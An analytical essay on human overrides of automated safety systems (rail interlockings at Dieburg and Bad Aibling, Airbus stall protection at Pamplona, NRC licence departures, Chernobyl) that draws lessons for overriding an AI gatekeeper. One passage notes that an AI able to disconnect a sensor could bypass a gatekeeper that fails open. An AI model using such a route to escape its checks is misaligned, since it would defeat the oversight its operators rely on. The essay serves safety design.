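The signaller had a sensible procedure for a suspected counting fault. He should have sent the next train through slowly, stopped it at the signal outside his station, confirmed which train it was, and watched the end of it go by. If the same train has gone in and come out, the section is empty and the signaller may reset the counter. But he cleared the signal too early. The lead train was still waiting there, so it came in, and he mistook it for the middle one.

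The signaller noticed that the train had been going too fast for one that was supposed to be moving slowly. He radioed the driver of the middle train, who correctly told him where he was. The signaller didn't believe him, asked again, and even tried to persuade him that he was somewhere else. The investigators timed these queries at 3:32 and 3:35, and the reset at 3:34. Half an hour later the last train entered the section on an ordinary clear signal, and its driver died when it hit the middle train standing there.

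At Bad Aibling, the substitute signal let a train pass a red signal, but the interlocking still had the line locked for the opposing train. At Dieburg, the signaller's reset changed the interlocking's record of the track. The interlocking then applied its rules correctly to a false record, and nobody needed an override to let the last train in.

An AI gatekeeper would have the same weak point if operators could declare a sensor faulty or correct the world model's current state. As with a change to the specification, the override log would look normal, so these corrections need controls at least as strict as those on overrides. The investigators similarly concluded that nobody should intervene in safety-rated equipment solely on the basis of a display that isn't safety-rated.

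### Presuming that a block has a reason

Both signallers went wrong when a signal would not clear, a situation for which Switzerland has a rule. The signaller must assume that somebody has left out a step or that there is an operational reason why the signal won't clear, and may treat it as a fault only after ruling these out. Pachl reports that DB Netz, the Deutsche Bahn company that ran the tracks, adopted the same wording in an instruction in the summer of 2018.

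A railway magazine objected that asking why a signal won't clear is common sense and needs no rule. Pachl replied that signallers do ask but often find it hard to get the right answer. He named two other German cases from 2017, a collision and a near miss, in which the decisive errors came at this stage. He also wanted the general rule to come with practical help with diagnosis. Such help seems necessary, since the Dieburg signaller still mistook a correct warning for a fault four years after DB Netz adopted the presumption. The rulebook had no specific instruction for an occupied section without a train number.

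Railway signallers can reasonably presume that a refusal is correct because interlockings seldom refuse without cause. If an AI gatekeeper often blocked safe actions because it failed to find proofs for them, its operators would learn to distrust its blocks. After fifty wrong blocks, a rule telling them to presume that the next one was right would probably have little effect. Reducing wrong blocks would therefore also help prevent mistaken overrides.

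A second person can help when the first has misread the situation. German rules for sending a train past a red signal on a line like Bad Aibling's were written for stations that each had their own signaller, who would contact the other and wait for confirmation. Centralising the work had unintentionally removed this check, because one man now controlled both stations. The investigators noted that he would have had to exchange the messages with himself.

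At Dieburg the driver knew where his train was, but he had no power to stop the reset. A colleague looking at the signaller's screen might well have approved the reset. *Train collision Altheim (Hesse) halt* proposes that when a driver's report and a display disagree, another decision-maker should settle the matter while trains wait. It also proposes redesigning the clearance procedure so that the signaller has to wait for a message from somebody else, such as the driver.

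### Limiting the damage of a mistake

Railways can also plan for mistaken overrides by making them less dangerous. They usually have the train run on sight, which means slowly enough for the driver to stop short of anything that appears ahead.

According to Pachl, nearly all railways have a signal that lets a driver pass a red one, but almost everywhere it requires the driver to run on sight. On Dutch and North American railways, it also works only if the interlocking has locked the route. Those railways don't require signallers to record each use, because the override cannot bypass the locking and low speed makes up for the missing check on whether the track is free. The European Train Control System, the common standard for signalling in the driver's cab, has an on-sight mode but no equivalent of the German signal. The Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung found that only Germany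 and Austria let signallers use such a signal freely without on-sight running or a significant speed limit.

Swiss practice goes further by requiring the first train over a section with a fault to always run on sight, even if the signaller has all the information needed to conclude that the track is free. Later trains may run at normal speed once the signaller has met the conditions. Pachl supports this rule, arguing that the worst errors nearly always happen during the change from normal working to the fallback procedure, when the signaller is surprised, under stress and still trying to understand the situation. He knew of no harm from the rule to Swiss punctuality, which is among the best in Europe.

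In 2018 DB Netz also adopted part of this rule. When a signaller uses special authority, including the substitute signal, to send trains past a red signal, the first train must now run on sight.

At Bad Aibling this might not have prevented the collision. Only the eastbound train would have gone slowly, because the westbound train had an ordinary clear signal and was coming round a bend at full speed. But any collision would have been less forceful, and the signaller would have had longer to notice the mistake and call the drivers.

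The German rule, as Pachl describes it, would not have covered the last train at Dieburg, because that train had a normal clear signal. Pachl had recommended in 2018 that the first train should also run on sight when its signal would clear only after an axle-counter reset. After the collision, the Dieburg investigators proposed much the same as a temporary measure. To be safe, such a rule has to apply to the first train after the reset, because the signaller at Dieburg believed that one train had already gone through on sight.

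For the longer term they pointed to a "preparatory" reset, which some other railways already use. This keeps the section blocked until a further check succeeds, typically when the equipment correctly counts a train's axles in and out. The signaller can start the recovery but can't complete it without that check, so a mistaken reset would not by itself have given the last train a clear signal.

The Bad Aibling investigators also suggested disabling the substitute signal whenever a train has permission to come the other way. That would have prevented this accident. A fault in the opposing-train lock itself could then leave the signaller unable to use the substitute signal, but a slower procedure seems acceptable for that rare case. An AI gatekeeper's override could similarly lift the check that has failed and leave the most important prohibitions in force.

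Germany still has the substitute signal. The *Bahn-Glossar* published by the trade magazine *Deine Bahn* in October 2025 describes it as a way to let a train pass a red signal without a written order. In 2018 Pachl found no consistent policy on installing it, even in new computer-based interlockings. Some regions hardly installed it any more, while others still installed it in large numbers.

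## An airliner whose protection the pilots could not countermand: Pamplona, 2014

A German signaller can override the interlocking by pressing a button, but Airbus pilots have no such button for the computers that limit what they can do with the controls. On 5 November 2014, those computers pushed down the nose of a Lufthansa A321 carrying 109 people over northern Spain, because two frozen sensors made an ordinary climb look like the start of a stall. As at Dieburg, the equipment applied its rules correctly to false data. The pilots stopped the descent by pulling hard on the stick, but they needed most of an hour and help from the ground to find a way to turn the protection off.

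### Hard limits and soft limits

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. The air then stops flowing smoothly over the wing, which loses much of its lift. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers that move the control surfaces, so the computers can block a command that would stall or overstress the aircraft. Engineers call this flight-envelope protection. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which the aircraft flies safely.

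Airbus uses hard limits, so a pilot who pulls the stick all the way back gets only the highest angle of attack the computers allow. The main argument for this is that a pilot about to hit a mountain can pull all the way back at once, without having to judge how close the aircraft is to a stall.

Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, such as the 777, have soft limits. The controls get heavier as the aircraft nears the limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can go past it. Boeing reasons that the pilot has final responsibility and may face a situation the designers never thought of, in which damaging the aircraft is better than hitting the ground.

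Boeing lets pilots override the protection through the control column, but Airbus does not while the computers are working normally. The Airbus approach makes sense if the computers' reading of the angle of attack is more accurate than the pilot's estimate, which it usually is.

### Two frozen sensors

The fullest account of the flight is the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau. Much of the report's technical analysis came from Airbus.

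The A321 had three angle-of-attack sensors, small heated vanes that turn with the airflow, each feeding its own air data unit. The aircraft left Bilbao for Munich at 7:48 a.m. in rain, with the co-pilot flying. About eight minutes later, as it climbed through 19,500 feet in air at −35°C, one vane froze. A second froze within about a minute, but the third kept working. The flight recorder shows the frozen vanes stuck at 4.2° and 4.6°, while Airbus's analysis gives a single figure of 4.5°.

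To catch a bad sensor, the flight control computers compared each reading with the mean of all three and rejected any air data unit whose reading was too far from it. This works well when one sensor fails, but when two fail at similar values, the working sensor is the one more likely to be rejected. Suppose the true angle is 1.5° and two sensors are stuck at 4.5°. The mean is 3.5°, so the working sensor is 2° away from it and each stuck one is only 1° away. Whatever the true angle, the working sensor is twice as far from the mean as two sensors stuck at the same value. The computers also used only units 1 and 2 to calculate the angle of attack unless they had rejected one of them, so the third sensor's correct reading had no effect on the protection.

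A stuck reading of 4.5° did no harm at first because it was below AlphaProt, the threshold at which the protection activates. AlphaProt falls as the aircraft's Mach number (its speed relative to the speed of sound) rises, so it dropped to the stuck reading as the A321 accelerated.

The captain saw the band that marks the threshold rising unusually quickly on the speed display. The co-pilot reduced the rate of climb from about 800 to 500 feet per minute to let the aircraft gain speed. This would have widened the margin if the sensors had been working, but because they were frozen, it narrowed the margin further, as the threshold fell with increasing speed.

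At 8:03:52 he disconnected the autopilot. The threshold was then 4.2°, already below the frozen reading, but with the autopilot engaged the protection activates only when the reading is one degree above the threshold. Disconnecting the autopilot removed that extra degree, and the protection activated immediately.

Once the protection is active, the stick position sets a target angle of attack. Releasing the stick sets the target to AlphaProt, and holding it fully back sets it to the maximum, AlphaMax, which was 5.8° at that moment. If the measured angle is higher than the target, the computers lower the nose until the two match. Here the measured angle was frozen, so the two could not match and the nose kept going down.

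Over 15 seconds, the co-pilot pulled the stick as far as three-quarters of the way back. The aircraft still went from 4.5° nose-up to 3.5° nose-down, and its descent reached 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after disconnecting the autopilot, he said the aircraft was barely responding. The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back, and the nose began to rise. At 8:04:54 the computers rejected the third air data unit, the only one with a working sensor. By 8:05:20 the aircraft was level at about 27,000 feet, having lost some 4,000 feet, and the captain was holding the stick two-thirds of the way back.

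He had about a third of the stick's travel left. AlphaMax also falls as speed rises, and if it had dropped below the frozen reading, even a fully pulled stick would have requested a smaller angle than the computers were measuring. EASA, the European aviation regulator, later warned that in the worst case the nose-down order "cannot be stopped with backward sidestick inputs, even in the full backward position". The warning appears in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015), an order from the US Federal Aviation Administration.

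### Fifty-five minutes

The crew checked their airspeed against the handbook's tables and found it correct. They searched the same handbook for a procedure that fitted and found none. They reset two other computers, the flight augmentation computers, one after the other, and nothing changed. The autopilot would not re-engage and the trim was limited, so the captain had to keep the stick more than halfway back just to stay level. Then they turned to the airline's engineers, by text message:

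| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:11 | The aircraft automatically sends the engineers the readings of all three sensors. |
| 8:24 | The crew describe the problem and ask whether they may reset both augmentation computers at once. |
| 8:27 | The engineers say yes, but warn that this would put the aircraft into Alternate Law, a mode with fewer protections. |
| 8:31 | The crew report the constant pull and a fault message about sensor 3. The engineers suggest looking up the sensor readings and, if necessary, switching off air data unit 3. |
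| 8:36 | The crew switch off unit 3. Nothing changes, so they switch it back on. |
| 8:52 | The engineers write that sensors 1 and 2 may be frozen and reading too high. If the problem continues, the crew should switch off units 1 and 2. |
| 8:57 | The engineers add that switching off unit 2 may be enough. |
| 8:59 | The crew switch off unit 2. |

The aircraft went into Alternate Law, the captain could let go of the stick, and the autopilot worked again. They landed safely in Munich at 9:49.

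The fault message had pointed to the one sensor that was working, and the engineers' first advice followed the message. The readings that settled the matter had reached the ground at 8:11, but it took 41 minutes for anyone to tell the crew what they probably meant. The delay is understandable, because reaching that conclusion meant suspecting the two sensors that agreed with each other and clearing the one the aircraft had reported as faulty. A person judging whether a gatekeeper's refusal is wrong will often start from the gatekeeper's own diagnosis, which the fault behind the refusal may also have corrupted.

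### Turning off a protection by starving it of data

The crew had no switch for the protection itself. Switching off unit 2 stopped it because the computers had already rejected unit 3. That left only unit 1, and the computers do not run the high angle-of-attack protection on a single source. The crew had not given the computers better data, since the sensor connected to unit 1 stayed frozen until the descent into Munich.

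This indirect override had serious drawbacks. The crew had to know how the computers choose between sensors and what they do when too few are available, and a pilot can't be expected to work that out while holding an aircraft level by force. It also removed more than the faulty protection, because Alternate Law keeps only some of the limits. On the A320 family it normally drops the limit on bank angle, which was not at fault here. Unlike the use of the hose at Illiopolis, this override was easy to review afterwards, because the flight recorder and the text messages preserved what the crew did and when.

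The workaround existed because Airbus gives pilots more authority when the computers lose their data. A gatekeeper that fails closed blocks every action when it can't complete its check, so operators who disconnected a bad gauge would lock themselves out. A designer who wants an AI's gatekeeper to fail closed therefore needs to build in an override, because the operators won't be able to improvise one. If the gatekeeper instead opens when it loses data, an AI that can disconnect a sensor could bypass it.

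Besides refusing commands, the A321's protection took control of the aircraft, as the backup controller in ARIA's design does after a failed check. If the backup controller uses the same bad readings that caused the refusal, the action it takes as a precaution may be dangerous, and an override that only admits the main controller's next proposal may not stop that action.

### The procedure that already existed

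Airbus had written an emergency procedure for frozen sensors almost two years before the flight. EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012), an emergency order dated 17 December, describes an A330 on which all the angle-of-attack sensors became blocked during a climb. The protection activated when the aircraft's Mach number increased. Investigators suspected that the cone-shaped plates on which the sensors were mounted had caused the blockage. According to EASA's *AD 2012-0236R1*, the plates were a safety improvement meant to protect the sensors from ice crystals.

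The procedure in Airbus' *A318/A319/A320/A321 Temporary Revision TR286 issue 1.0 AOA Blocked* (2012) would have been very useful over Pamplona. Pilots were to keep one air data unit on and turn off the other two. One listed symptom was the protection band moving rapidly by more than 30 knots in a turn with the autopilot on, and flight 1829 was turning when the captain noticed the band rising. Pilots were also not to increase speed, but the co-pilot, who had no reason to know this, was trying to do so.

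But the procedure applied only to aircraft with the suspect plates. Once an airline had fitted flat plates, it had to take the procedure out of the manual, and in 2013 the FAA made both steps compulsory for American operators. The BFU does not say whether the Lufthansa aircraft had ever carried the procedure, so it's unclear whether its removal explains why the crew found nothing. Either way, tying the procedure to one suspected cause was a mistake, because sensors can freeze for other reasons and a pilot who sees the nose dropping can't see which plates are on the fuselage.

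Airbus sent airlines a new procedure on 8 December 2014, and EASA made it mandatory for every aircraft in the A320 family the next day, 34 days after the Pamplona flight. EASA's *Airplane Flight Manual* (2014) did the same for the A330 and A340. If the aircraft is above its minimum selectable speed and the nose keeps dropping while the pilots pull back on the sidestick, they must immediately turn off two of the three air data units. They don't have to work out which sensors have frozen or consult anyone first. The FAA estimated that updating the manual would take an hour and cost $85 per aircraft.

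After pilots follow the new procedure, the speed display may show the stall-warning range in the wrong place, and the procedure suggests flying by the symbol that shows the aircraft's actual path. EASA (2018) found that a backup speed scale, which Airbus had developed for when ice corrupts the normal airspeed readings, could also be wrong if ice affected two angle-of-attack sensors, because it calculated speed from them.

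Fixing the cause took much longer. After receiving a report that certain sensors seemed more vulnerable to harsh conditions, the FAA required airlines in 2017 to replace some sensors and test the heating of others. New software was meant to detect blocked sensors, including several at once, and the FAA required a version for the A320 family in 2016. On the A330, upgraded software missed some blockages, so the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2018) required another upgrade. *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required a further upgrade for the A320 family, costing up to $8,225 for each of 1,250 American aircraft. The pilots' union asked the FAA to cut the deadline for the A320 model from 36 months to 24, but the FAA refused.

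A simple override that pilots could use at once therefore covered the risk during the years it took to improve the gate. This seems the right order. In 2019, however, EASA ruled that airlines could no longer keep the 2014 procedure in the manuals of modified aircraft, so their pilots depend on the new equipment to catch every case the procedure was for. The A330's first software upgrade is a reason to worry that it won't.

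### What a proof of the software can cover

In 2003 Astrée, a program developed by Patrick Cousot's group at the École normale supérieure in Paris, proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 was free of run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or producing a number too large for the memory set aside for it. The software had about 132,000 lines of code. The group later did the same for the A380. These results do not cover the A321's computers.

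A proof of this kind would have made no difference. It shows that the program is free of certain errors for every input in the permitted range, and 4.5° is an ordinary angle of attack. A more ambitious proof could show that the software always does what its designers specified. That proof would probably have held too, because the FAA describes the aircraft's behaviour as a "pitch down per design".

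To rule out what happened at Pamplona, the proof would have to cover the air outside the aircraft. It might show, for example, that if at least two of the three sensors are right, the protection activates only when the aircraft is actually close to a stall. That theorem would be valuable, but although true, it would not have helped on flight 1829, because two sensors were wrong. In the terms used for the dam, the incident was a wrong block caused by bad sensor data.

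That theorem's condition is easier to accept when sensors fail independently. Like the safeguards at Illiopolis, these sensors are not independent, because all three vanes fly through the same cloud. EASA's orders mention the A330 incident of 2012, the A321 incident of 2014 and further multiple blockages in 2015. Three sensors of the same design protect much better against one faulty part than against weather that affects all three, and the same is true of an AI gatekeeper that takes its three readings from identical gauges.

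A proof about software also assumes that the computer runs the software correctly. In November 2025 EASA issued another emergency order for the A320 family, after Airbus found that strong solar radiation could expose a weakness in the flight controls. Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025) connects the order to a JetBlue A320 that briefly descended without a command before the autopilot corrected it. Early evidence suggested that the fault was in one of the elevator aileron computers, the type that had acted on the frozen readings in 2014.

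### When the limit helps

Pamplona is weak evidence against hard limits in general, because when a protection works, often nothing happens and few people write about it. *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed, Triggering of High Angle of Attack Protection* (2014), by the BEA, the French air accident investigators, is an exception. In July 2012 an Air France A321 slowed on its approach to Paris without the crew noticing, and the protection triggered. Nobody was hurt and the aircraft was undamaged. An override would have been little use to the pilots, because they did not know they were in trouble.

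Pilots who rely on a protection are in danger when it fails without warning. In November 2008 an A320 on a check flight near Perpignan, in southern France, stalled and fell into the sea, killing all seven people on board. AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010) reports that technicians had rinsed the aircraft without covering its sensors, and the water inside two of them froze at altitude. The crew slowed down at low altitude to demonstrate the protection, but the stuck sensors kept it from activating. Much the same fault as at Pamplona therefore caused the opposite error, in which the protection failed to block something it should have blocked. The override of December 2014 would not have helped the crew, because the protection had not activated.

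False sensor data has also endangered Boeing aircraft, although Boeing prefers to give pilots final authority. On the 737 MAX, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty angle-of-attack reading, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. MCAS was not one of Boeing's soft limits, and pilots could cut off its control of the trim with a pair of switches. The crew of the second aircraft did so, but by then they were flying too fast to move the trim by hand. An off switch is much less useful if pilots take too long to recognise that they need it.

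In the Hudson River ditching, a hard limit both helped and hindered the pilot. On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 lost nearly all thrust after hitting geese over New York, and its captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the river. All 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2010 report concluded that the protections let him pull the stick fully back without risking a stall. He had been flying more slowly than he intended, which made it harder to soften the touchdown and contributed to the fuselage damage. But the computers also damped his last pull, so the nose rose less than he commanded. With softer limits he might have raised it further and hit the water more gently, or he might have stalled just above the river.

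## The nuclear operator's legal right to break the rules in an emergency

Before 1983, American nuclear operators could often reach the right valve in an emergency, but the plant's licence might forbid them to touch it, and the regulations allowed no exception. The pilots over Pamplona had the opposite problem, because they were allowed to turn the protection off but had no switch for doing so. In 1983 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, gave operators a legal right to depart from the licence when the public's safety depends on it.

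Two short paragraphs in Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, 50.54(x) and (y), set out this right. Paragraph (x) gives the conditions for departing from the rules. Paragraph (y) requires prior approval from at least a senior operator, someone the NRC has licensed to supervise the people at the controls.

This legal right is much more than ARIA's documents give the engineer at the dam, but it is only permission. An AI's gatekeeper would physically block the action, so its operators would need a working override as well as the right to use it.

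### What the conditions exclude

A reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which limit how the plant may run, require its safety equipment to work, and prescribe what to do when something fails. Paragraph (x) permits "reasonable action that departs from a license condition or a technical specification". It doesn't mention the NRC's other regulations, so it doesn't generally permit operators to ignore the law.

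The operator may break the rules only in an emergency, not for a test, for maintenance or to keep selling electricity. Neither the operator at Illiopolis nor the signaller at Bad Aibling could have met this condition, because a stuck valve or a signal that won't clear is not an emergency in itself. Having to say what the emergency was might have made either of them stop and think.

The action must also be needed immediately. If there is time to ask the NRC to amend the licence, the plant has to ask.

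The operator may break the rules only to protect public health and safety, not to save an expensive turbine. The NRC's guide to reporting events includes the plant's workers among the people the operator may act to protect.

Finally, the operator may break the rules only if no permitted action that would give "adequate or equivalent protection" is immediately apparent. If such an action is apparent, the operator has to take it, even if a forbidden one would protect people better. If an engineer finds a permitted solution a week later, after consulting the manuals, that does not show that the operator broke the law, because the solution had to be apparent during the emergency.

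The engineer at the dam would probably meet all of these conditions, because every action the gatekeeper allows would let the town flood. The rule wouldn't tell her how to weigh the town against the four people in the house, since all of them are members of the public. It would give her the authority to decide, and the NRC's equivalent would judge afterwards whether she had been reasonable.

### From Three Mile Island to the rule

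In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. During the accident the operators needed to close off the accumulators, tanks that use pressurised nitrogen to push water into the reactor when its pressure drops. Otherwise nitrogen could have followed the water into the core. But the technical specifications prohibited closing them off while the reactor was at substantial pressure, which it still was. Nobody had foreseen the situation when the plant got its licence.

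In the terms used for the dam, the specification had left out a case. A review group of NRC staff recommended that the agency adopt a firm policy on whether a licence still binds a plant in an emergency. The NRC (1982) announced its proposal three years after the accident and acknowledged that plants had been reluctant to act against their licences.

The proposal listed other ways a licence could hinder the response to an emergency. Several pieces of equipment might fail together, or an accident might take a different course from the one a procedure was written for. A routine test might also fall due during an emergency and distract the crew or put equipment they needed out of use.

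In *Staff Requirements* (1982), Samuel Chilk, the Commission's secretary, recorded the decision to publish the proposal. All five Commissioners supported it, but the formal vote was 4–0 because Victor Gilinsky was away.

The review group had wanted the most senior plant and NRC staff available to agree to each departure. The Commission rejected the requirement for NRC agreement, arguing that it would amount to amending the licence without following the amendment procedure and would shift responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator. The NRC employee on site might also be unqualified to judge.

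Another good reason to leave NRC staff out of the decision to depart from the rules is that the agency can then judge it more independently. If staff had agreed to the departure, the agency would later be reviewing its own decision.

Gilinsky wanted a senior operator to make the decision because, as he understood it, ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the basis and importance of the technical specifications. The Sterigenics explosion showed why we should ask whether anyone who holds an override has had such training and testing on the rules they can override.

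Commissioners John Ahearne and James Asselstine objected that the proposal gave plants little guidance on which situations qualified and gave NRC staff no standard for deciding when to punish a departure from the rules. The chairman agreed, so the Commission published the criticism as its own and asked for comments on it. The current rule still does not list qualifying emergencies. That seems defensible, since it is meant to cover situations nobody foresaw, and a list would eventually have gaps like those in the technical specifications.

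The Commission expected to disagree sometimes with an operator's judgement, but it would take enforcement action only if the departure from the licence had been unreasonable in the circumstances. Without that assurance the right would be of little use, because an operator who expected a penalty for every honest mistake would follow the licence instead.

### Can a manager overrule the senior operator?

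The NRC interprets "as a minimum" in paragraph (y) as referring to rank, so a senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. Most readers would instead take the paragraph to mean that a senior operator has to approve every departure and that others may have to approve it too.

The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft published for comment, says that if staff more senior than the senior operator are available, the decision to depart from licence requirements in an emergency passes to them as higher authorities in the chain of command. They don't need an operator's licence or the senior operator's agreement. The NRC took the same position when it adopted the rule allowing such departures in 1983, and an NRC official repeated it to a power company in 1986.

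Confusion arose after 2004, when the NRC approved an industry template for security plans. The template required the emergency director, the highest-ranking person at the plant, to get a senior operator's approval. The NRC explained that this was one acceptable way to comply, and that each plant could choose whether to require both people.

So a manager may order a departure that the senior operator opposes. By the same logic, a manager may presumably refuse one that the operator wants, although the draft doesn't discuss that case. This gives up much of what Gilinsky wanted. A plant manager may know the technical specifications very well, but the NRC doesn't read the rule as requiring it.

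The NRC's reading has some merit, because in a long emergency the manager may know about the evacuation, the weather and the other reactors on the site, while the senior operator sees only one control room. But a higher-ranking person can also be further from the facts. On 12 March 2011, during the Fukushima Daiichi accident in Japan, a senior executive of the plant's owner phoned from the prime minister's office and told the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into a reactor. Yoshida pretended to obey and kept pumping. The template's arrangement looks better when both people can be reached, since it requires one person with authority and one with proven knowledge of the plant.

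### What happens after a departure

The plant must report a departure to the NRC by telephone. In 1982 the Commission wanted the call before the action if time allowed, and otherwise as soon as possible; the plant must now call within one hour. It must then file a written event report, and the NRC can ask for further statements. This is a stronger check than the signaller's own log at Bad Aibling, because the report goes quickly to an outside body that can investigate.

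Staff at the Turkey Point plant in Florida used this right during Hurricane Andrew, which struck the plant in August 1992. The plant's procedures called for hot shutdown at least two hours before hurricane-force winds arrived. The staff expected an orderly shutdown to take eight hours and, according to an NRC notice on the storm, began it about twelve hours before the predicted landfall.

Plant staff invoked paragraph (x) while both reactors were in hot shutdown. According to the NRC (1993), they decided not to enter the containment, the sealed building around a reactor, to connect required equipment. The agency's reporting guide, which does not name the plant, describes what appears to be the same storm. Winds exceeded 140 miles per hour, both reactors lost outside power, and all personnel withdrew to protected buildings.

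This override was unusual because the plant used it to skip a required action. It resembles the Commission's example of a routine task that falls due at the worst possible time. An AI's gatekeeper could cause the same problem if its specification required some actions as well as forbidding others.

A single case is little evidence of how often operators use the right or how well they judge. The Commission expected them to use it rarely. Every departure requires a written report under its own heading, so someone could count them, but nobody seems to have published a total.

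### When there is time to ask

Paragraph (x) doesn't apply when nobody is in immediate danger, even if a licence condition would force a plant to shut down for no good reason. Suppose a pump breaks, the technical specifications allow three days to fix it, and the repair will take four. The plant can instead ask the NRC for a notice of enforcement discretion, which is a promise not to enforce a particular condition for a short time.

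The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023) treats steady operation and full shutdown as a reactor's two safest states, and moving between them can add risk. Shutting down is therefore not automatically the cautious choice, just as keeping the spillway shut was not, and a safety regulator may have good reason to let a plant keep running outside its licence.

The head of the NRC's regional office, or a delegate, decides whether to grant discretion, with the agreement of headquarters. The plant has to explain why it could not reasonably have avoided the problem, why there is no time to amend the licence, and what it will do to offset the risk. It must obey the licence while the NRC considers the request. The NRC can't use discretion to let a plant exceed a safety limit in its licence, and can't grant it after the violation has happened.

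There is also a numerical test, which limits the added probability of damage to the reactor core:

added probability = (core damage frequency with the fault − normal core damage frequency) × duration

The result should be no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million. Suppose, using invented figures, that the broken pump raises the frequency from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The added probability is about 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ over five days, which is within the limit, and about 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ over seven days, which exceeds it. A second limit, ten times lower, applies to a large early release of radioactive material. The NRC also accepts a defensible argument without numbers, so the limits are less strict than they look.

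An AI gatekeeper could use the same formula to set a time limit on an override. The limit would be only as good as the risk estimate, though, and a model that has just wrongly blocked an action is a poor source for that estimate.

The NRC tries to hold these calls on a recorded line. The plant must send a written request within two working days, even if the NRC refused, and an inspector follows up on every approval. The NRC can end the permission early for any reason. It can still punish the plant for whatever caused the problem, which discourages managers from using the procedure as a substitute for maintenance.

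The time limits have tightened. Guidance from the NRC (1999) let regional offices grant up to 14 days. Under the 2023 guidance, requests for more than five days should be rare, and one of the criteria is a justification for any period beyond 72 hours.

The 1999 guidance also covered severe weather, when a region may badly need a plant's electricity. NRC staff could then weigh the harm of a power cut against the radiological risk of running outside the licence. A government body or responsible independent organisation, not the plant, had to assess the emergency, and the plant had to give the NRC the official's name and telephone number. This safeguard is sensible because the trade-off goes beyond reactor safety and a company that sells electricity has a financial interest in the outcome.

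If the problem will last longer, the NRC can change the licence itself. Together these routes form a ladder:

| Time available | Route | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Departure under paragraph (x) | A senior operator, or a more senior person at the plant |
| Hours | Enforcement discretion | The NRC's regional head, with headquarters' agreement |
| Days | Emergency amendment | The NRC, telling the public afterwards |
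| Up to a few weeks | Exigent amendment | The NRC, after a shortened public notice |
| Longer | Ordinary amendment | The NRC, after at least 30 days for public comment |

The times in the table are approximate, but the principle suits gatekeepers. The person on the spot decides alone only while nobody else can be consulted in time, and the public is consulted before any lasting change when the schedule permits. Under this principle, the engineer at the dam could open the spillway tonight but couldn't rewrite the specification.

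### Departures for national security

Another paragraph, 50.54(dd), allows a plant to depart from its licence in a national-security emergency. It doesn't belong on the ladder because its purpose is different. The departure must be immediately needed for "national security objectives", which the national command authority designates through the NRC, and there must be no immediately apparent permitted action that would meet those objectives.

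Only an act of Congress or an order from the President can establish a national security emergency, which makes this power closer to a constitutional emergency power than to the senior operator's power. Paragraph (y) applies only to departures under (x), so it doesn't require a senior operator to approve a departure made for national security.

The operator's right to break the licence for public safety normally continues alongside this power, but the NRC may direct otherwise during a national-security emergency. The government could therefore suspend that right while asking plants to break the licence for another reason. Some situations may justify this, but it is a large power to grant in a subordinate clause. An override created for safety can end up alongside one that serves whatever aims the government has at the time, and the same mechanism might trigger both.

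### Plants that need no operator

In March 2026 the NRC published Part 53, a new set of rules for licensing reactors. It distinguishes plants that depend on people to limit an accident from "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, whose design should limit an accident without any operator action.

Both kinds of plant keep the right to depart from the licence, under the same conditions as in paragraph (x). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements*, a senior operator must approve the departure at plants that depend on people, but a generally licensed reactor operator may approve it at self-reliant plants. This new category of operator has its own rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, which replace the usual ones on licensing operators and senior operators at self-reliant plants. Part 53 also has the one-hour deadline for telling the NRC, and the Code of Federal Regulations'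 *Specific terms and conditions of licenses* repeats the national-security power.

The NRC has thus kept a human override even where the design should make human action unnecessary. Under Part 53, a person must approve a departure from the licence. But when a plant adjusts its output to follow demand on the grid, an automatic system may by itself reject a demand that would threaten safe operation.

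A lighter requirement is reasonable if the plant can stay safe without operator action, since a mistaken operator should be able to do less damage. But a departure from the rules might interfere with the features that keep the plant safe. The person approving it may also have had little practice at handling trouble, the same concern Pachl raised about bored signallers.

### Chernobyl: protections disabled for a test

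The operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, disabled protections on 25 and 26 April 1986, when there was no emergency. They were testing whether a turbine spinning down could power pumps until the backup generators started. They isolated the emergency core cooling system, which would have flooded the reactor with water after a major leak, and blocked a signal that would have shut the reactor down when the turbines stopped. The reactor exploded during the test.

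None of this could have met the conditions of paragraph (x). Nobody needed protecting, the test was not urgent, and the operators had the obvious alternative of calling it off.

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, at first put most of the blame on the operators' violations. Its 1986 report relied on what Soviet experts had told a meeting in Vienna. In 1992, with better information, the group revised that judgement in its INSAG-7 report.

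The group now found that the plant's rules had allowed operators to isolate the emergency cooling system if the chief engineer approved, and he had. It also found that the isolation had no effect on how the accident began or developed, though it still thought that running the reactor at half power for about eleven hours without the system showed a poor attitude to safety. The plant's procedures also allowed the turbine signal to be blocked at low power. The bypasses were therefore mostly authorised, and they explained much less of the disaster than people had supposed.

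INSAG-7 put much more weight on the reactor's design. The operators had broken the rules by withdrawing nearly all the control rods, leaving the equivalent of about eight in the core when they were required to shut the reactor down below fifteen. But no interlock enforced the limit, and the operators had no convenient display of the figure. They also didn't know why it mattered so much. The rods had graphite sections at their ends, so inserting them from the fully withdrawn position briefly increased the reaction in the lower part of the core. Pressing the emergency shutdown button may well have set off the final surge of power.

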